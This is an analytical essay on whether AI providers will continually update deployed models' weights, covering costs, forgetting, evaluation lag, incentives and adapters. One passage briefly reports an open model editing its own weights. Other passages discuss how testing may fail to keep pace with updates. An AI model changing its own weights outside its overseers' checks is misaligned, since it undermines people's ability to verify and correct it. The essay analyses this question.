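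Patel and Kokotajlo were forecasting models that learn on the job, which is harder to achieve than frequent updates. Patel's example was an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. Kokotajlo expects this sooner than Patel does because he thinks AI systems will first become superhuman programmers and then speed up the research. Companies were paying for training environments that taught models particular skills, such as using a web browser. By December 2025, Patel (2025) was arguing that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not imminent if they won't.

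A small 2026 survey linked to the LessWrong sequence on continual learning has published answers from nine AI safety researchers. Seven of them gave a probability that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years. Five of the seven put it below 50%, and three of those below 30%. The answers to each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points, so an average would mean very little. One respondent gave 40% for widespread use but would have given 65% for working prototypes that were not widely used because of cost, reliability or security. The question was also ambiguous, because some respondents thought the survey's definition covered only changes to weights.

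### An argument in five premises

The forecasts mostly come without a full argument. The case for daily updates to general models needs at least these premises:

1. Computing an update is cheap.
2. The losses it causes can stay acceptable.
3. Testers can verify this as fast as updates arrive.
4. Someone with the authority to release the update will accept the remaining risk.
5. Memory, skill files and regular new base models will not do the job as well.

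The last premise matters because if notes and new models worked equally well, providers would have little reason to risk daily weight updates, even if they could make them.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so it can be doubtful even when each is likely. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the conclusion would have only a 33% chance (0.8⁵). The true figure would be somewhat higher because the premises are not independent, as better tests would also make people more willing to accept the risk.

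### Computing an update is cheap

This is the best-supported premise. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each weight the model uses. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token, and the update trains on two billion tokens. The total is

6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations

A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 830 hours to compute the update, so 170 processors could finish in five hours. At three dollars per processor-hour, the update would cost roughly $2,500. These round numbers are illustrative, but a large provider could afford many such updates a day even if each cost ten times as much.

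Some changes may not need ordinary training. In early November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra had directly edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The Rio Times called this the closest precedent for the experiment, run in a few hours on one graphics chip, in which an open model edited its own weights. Such a small edit probably made the model use an ability it already had rather than teaching it much mathematics, just as brief retraining can reverse spurious forgetting.

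The strongest objection is that an update that takes little compute can still be an inefficient way to teach a model one lesson. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) compares a model that summarises documents with one that works as an employee. The summariser sees thousands of similar documents. Baseten considers continual learning for such narrow tasks essentially solved, because a company can retrain the model when its data changes. A model working as an employee may be given an instruction only once and have to follow it from then on.

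If a manager tells an assistant once that large invoices need a second signature, that sentence will have almost no effect in a training batch of two billion tokens. The provider could generate many paraphrases of it, as Lin and colleagues did with their trivia facts, but each repetition also raises the chance that training will disturb something else. A person could add the same instruction to a memory file in seconds.

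### The losses can stay acceptable

The experiments with on-policy training and self-distillation support this premise, but they used small models and only a few rounds of training, whereas a model updated daily for a year would go through 365 rounds.

Baseten argues that the problem gets worse as a model becomes more general. Each part of a network learns to respond to signals from other parts, so if an update changes one part's signal for "danger", the parts that receive it may no longer recognise it. This argument comes from the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks the brain avoids such mismatches by fixing its internal signals early in life. A model that handles only insurance claims has few other abilities that an update could disrupt, but an update to a general model has to preserve everything the model has learned.

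Baseten concludes that future systems will use thousands or millions of specialised models, with another model directing each request to the right one. This conclusion suits Baseten's business, which sells the infrastructure for running such models, and Baseten does not measure how much harder updates become as a model's range grows. A weaker version of the argument is convincing, though. Cursor could let its model get worse at French because its customers only wanted code, but the provider of a general assistant has customers who want French and has no unimportant ability to sacrifice.

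Preventing forgetting also conflicts with correcting mistakes. Baseten describes entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, which weakens the training signal when the model is confident and the new text contradicts it. This greatly reduces forgetting, because such contradictions cause the largest changes to the weights. But when the March library renames a function, the assistant is confident of the old name and the new documentation contradicts it. The method would then weaken the training signal for the correction that the programmers need.

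The premise therefore seems plausible for a narrow product, and nobody has publicly demonstrated it for a general frontier model over hundreds of updates.

### Testers can keep up with the updates

Suppose an outside institute takes four weeks to evaluate a model that the provider updates every five hours. By the time the institute publishes its report, the version it examined will be about 134 updates behind the current one. With daily updates, it would be 28 behind.

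The provider could start a separate four-week evaluation for every checkpoint and release each one only after it passed. It would then be running 134 evaluations at any time, and users would always have a model that was four weeks out of date. The training would also no longer be on-policy, because users would be reacting to a version 134 updates behind the one in training.

It is more practical to run quick automatic tests on every checkpoint, as Cursor did, and slower ones at intervals. Automatic tests will probably get faster and cheaper as computing does, which is the best argument for this premise. But quick tests can miss small losses and faults that nobody has thought to look for. Faster computers also won't speed up some of the slow evaluations. Experts need time to think of new attacks, and if a model gives subtly bad advice, weeks may pass before anyone sees the consequences.

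At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out that beginners in machine learning are taught that mixing training and testing is "almost a sin". A model that keeps learning after deployment does this. The 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (scychan) similarly points out that many of the methods companies use to shape a model's behaviour assume a single static base model.

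Dwarkesh Patel agrees, though he is confident that continual learning will arrive. He knows of little research on how to guarantee that a model will stay honest and resistant to manipulation while its weights constantly change. He compares the problem to raising children, who may pick up crazy ideologies and whose parents can only hope they have enough common sense. Unlike parents, who have to accept that uncertainty, a provider can avoid it by not updating the weights.

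Approving the update procedure instead of each version would make daily updates much easier to release, but the limits Usama and Qadir placed on changed answers did not work for open-ended chat.

### Someone will accept the remaining risk

Companies have commercial reasons to accept some risk. Patel expects learning from deployment to make being ahead more valuable. The provider with the best model attracts more users with harder work, and their feedback improves the model, which attracts still more users, so a provider that waits would fall behind. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from deployment, a competitor with a weaker model could have used those four months to catch up.

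Weight updates could also make it harder for customers to switch providers. Patel notes that a programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. If a model had spent months learning how a company works, changing provider would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one, and the provider could charge more as a result. He expects customers to foresee this and try to avoid it. Providers might then offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, or refuse their best models to those who don't.

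These incentives are real, but Patel may overstate how much they depend on weights. A memory feature also ties customers to a provider if they can't take the stored records with them. A firm that keeps its agents' notes in its own text files can move them to a competitor's model, which gives large customers a reason to prefer notes to weight updates. The advantage of being ahead may also be smaller than he suggests, because much of the feedback from ordinary use is noisy and many firms refuse to share the sessions a model would learn most from.

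Providers also have reasons to refuse. In a February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat, Amodei doubted that continual learning was necessary and suggested that preventing it might be one way to make AI systems safe. This was a change of emphasis from his company's earlier remarks, which had raised expectations. A respondent to the LessWrong survey thought that the laboratories had held back because a company can't know what users will write, and so can't control what the model would learn from them.

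Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* counts more than 20 startups whose main business is helping deployed systems learn from experience, but it calls routine weight updates a trust problem as well as a technical one. Businesses will want answers about privacy, poisoning, forgetting and rollback before they let a deployed model change itself. Gradient Flow guesses that weight updates will become routine first in high-volume, valuable work with clear feedback. That fits Cursor, which accepted the risk for a product whose mistakes its users could usually see. OpenAI, which would be responsible for far more if a general model went wrong, paused frontier training twice in 2026.

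Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, objects even to updates that work as intended. He compares continual learning with the social media algorithms that adapt to each user in real time. He worries about giving companies a fast, personal feedback loop when their interests differ from their users', and would rather they did not offer continual learning to the public.

Competition may make the premise come true, since one provider going ahead would put pressure on the rest to follow. But a serious accident could push regulators and customers the other way.

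### Notes and new models will not do the job as well

Patel's main argument for weight updates is an analogy with learning the saxophone. A student who has never touched the instrument tries to play, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next student, another beginner, reads the notes, tries to play and adds to them. However many students take part, the notes will never let the next one play well at the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to change the player. Patel argues that, in the same way, an AI that can carry what it learns between sessions only in text files will never do a whole job as well as a person.

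The analogy is convincing for skills a model lacks, but a current model is not a beginner at most of the work people give it. An experienced saxophonist, unlike someone who has never played, can make good use of a note that the hall has a bad echo or that the singer slows down before the last verse. A coding assistant trained on millions of programs is in a similar position when it reads a file about one company's database.

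Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, wrote in February 2026 that when he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a complex project, it looked through his earlier projects for similar problems. It might find that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months before, and plan for that step this time. Ball concluded that this was hard to distinguish from learning on the job, although the weights did not change. Mowshowitz expects skill files and context to be enough for most purposes. Lambert predicts that simply scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

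Ball's example shows a model recovering a fact and using it well, but not getting better at a kind of reasoning it found difficult, which is what the saxophone students need. Both arguments can therefore be right about different parts of a job. The disagreement about whether notes are enough is mostly about how much of office work depends on each part, which nobody has established.

Notes also have practical limits. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that the open model Kimi K2.5 tends to treat any note at the start of its context window as important. When the notes included an irrelevant one about an apple, Claude ignored it, while Kimi always mentioned it. An agent that collects notes for years will need to be good at ignoring most of them. The essay predicts that newer models will keep improving at this, and that memory will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

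Rereading also costs money. If a firm's agents load a 100,000-token handbook at the start of 10,000 sessions a day, they read a billion tokens of repeated text daily. Gradient Flow reports that several startups hope to reduce this cost by compressing frequently used information into the system. A stored key-value cache is one way to do this without changing the weights.

### What happens when the base model changes

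Regular new base models are a substitute for weight updates, and they also threaten to wipe them out. If a firm has trained its assistant for four months, its model is

θ_firm = θ_old + Δ

When the provider releases a new base model with weights θ_new, the firm can't simply use θ_new + Δ. The new model may have a different number of weights. Even if the sizes match, weights in the same position may do something different, so adding Δ could change the wrong ones.

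The firm therefore has to stay on the old model or train the new one, and Mowshowitz pointed out that this choice comes up every few months. If a new base model arrives every four months and retraining and testing take one month, the firm spends a quarter of its time on an outdated model.

Retraining also requires the firm to have kept its data. It can reuse worked examples, but records of users accepting or rejecting suggestions are less useful, because the suggestions came from the old model and training the new one on them would be off-policy. If the firm has kept an organised record of everything its model learned, it can use that record to retrain a new base model, but the new model could also look up much of it directly, which would reduce the need for weight updates.

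The policy analyst Samuel Hammond argued in February 2026 that weight updates may add little to what a model can learn in context as long as companies keep releasing smarter base models every few months. He expects attempts at continual learning to eventually convert each session into a small weight change, which the provider can check against the old model before the next session.

New base models are also an imperfect substitute for learning from deployment. They are usually more capable, but a provider doesn't train them on a firm's private methods, and an upgrade can be worse for a particular user. In *AI #197*, Zvi judged OpenAI's Astra 6.2 more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways, and he continued to work mostly with Claude Opus 5.5. If new models improved more slowly, what a model learned from deployment would become more valuable and last longer.

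### Why separate weights are expensive to serve

Giving each user or firm its own weights, instead of updating one shared model, adds a running cost on top of the training cost.

A processor has to read the model's weights from memory each time it produces a token. It can use one reading to produce the next token for many requests at once, which engineers call a batch. If reading the weights takes *R* seconds and the arithmetic for one request takes *C* seconds, the processor time per token in a batch of *n* requests is roughly

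max(*R*/*n*, *C*)

Reading takes most of the time when the batch is small. The time per token falls as the batch grows, until *n* reaches *R*/*C* and the arithmetic takes as long as the reading.

Patel estimates that this happens at more than 2,400 simultaneous requests for DeepSeek V3, an open model that uses only part of its weights for each token. A shared service can easily collect that many. A firm with its own version of the weights and 240 simultaneous requests would pay about ten times as much per token. Patel estimates that one person with a private copy would pay at least 100 times as much. The multiple is below 2,400 because a single request reads only the part of the model it uses. He calls these figures back-of-the-envelope, but the difference is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if they were substantially wrong.

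Large firms are therefore in a much better position than individuals. A company with 10,000 employees would reach 2,400 simultaneous requests if each employee had an agent producing text about a quarter of the time.

Adapters reduce the problem because users can share the main weights. For a user *u*, the model computes

*y* = *Wx* + *B_u* *A_u* *x*

The processor reads *W* once for the whole batch, since every request uses it, and then reads each user's *A_u* and *B_u*. In the earlier example, a rank-16 adapter had 1/128 as many numbers as the matrix it modified. If 2,400 requests come from 2,400 people with different adapters, the adapters together are about 19 times as large as the shared matrix, and reading takes about 20 times as long as without them. If the requests come from 24 firms with one adapter each, the adapters add only 24/128, or about 19%, to the reading. Real systems will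 differ, but adapters should work much better for firms than for individuals.

Storage is less of an obstacle. Transformer compares an adapter's size to that of a short iPhone video. If each adapter takes up 100 megabytes, adapters for a million users would take up 100 terabytes, while a million full copies of a one-terabyte model would take up 10,000 times as much.

Adapters still have limited room for new learning and depend on their base model. Every version also needs its own tests, so a provider that updates 1,000 firms' adapters each day has to check 1,000 new versions daily. Patel himself expects AI systems that learn from different experience to become less alike.

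### Which of the claims survive

These constraints do little to weaken the claim that updates will take little compute. Updates already do for narrow products, and a provider can afford them for larger models.

Weight updates are more likely to cause small, tolerable losses than to become harmless. Training can be much gentler than it was a few years ago, but to be harmless, hundreds of successive updates would have to preserve refusals, rare languages and everything else nobody thought to test.

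Daily updates to general models face the greatest difficulty, mostly from testing and authority. A provider could probably compute them now, but it lacks a way to show each day that the new version is still safe. It also lacks a strong enough reason to release the new version without that evidence while notes and new base models keep improving. The prediction is therefore doubtful for the next year or two, but it could still come true later.

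Large firms with specialised work will probably have their own weights, mainly as adapters. Full private copies for individuals are currently too expensive to serve, and a memory file can already hold most personal preferences.

The following observations would change these judgements.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap updates | A provider publishes low costs for updates to a frontier-size model | Companies give up live training because idle processors make it too expensive |
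| Harmless updates | Independent tests find few negative flips, and intact refusals, after hundreds of updates to a general model | Losses build up, or providers keep having to restart from old checkpoints |
| Daily updates | A provider releases dated daily versions of a general model, with test results for each | Providers train daily but still freeze a version for weeks before release |
| Separate weights | Private versions cost little more than the shared model, and their learning carries over to new base models | Firms abandon their private versions whenever a better base model appears |

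An experiment could also test whether notes are enough. A firm could run two copies of the same agent on the same work for six months, one that only writes notes and one that also updates its weights, and then test both on new tasks from that job. If the copy that updates its weights did clearly better, that would strongly support Patel's saxophone argument. The firm should then move both copies to a new base model, give the weight-updating copy time to retrain, and repeat the comparison. If the advantage disappeared, it would be worth much less to a firm that expects to change models every few months.
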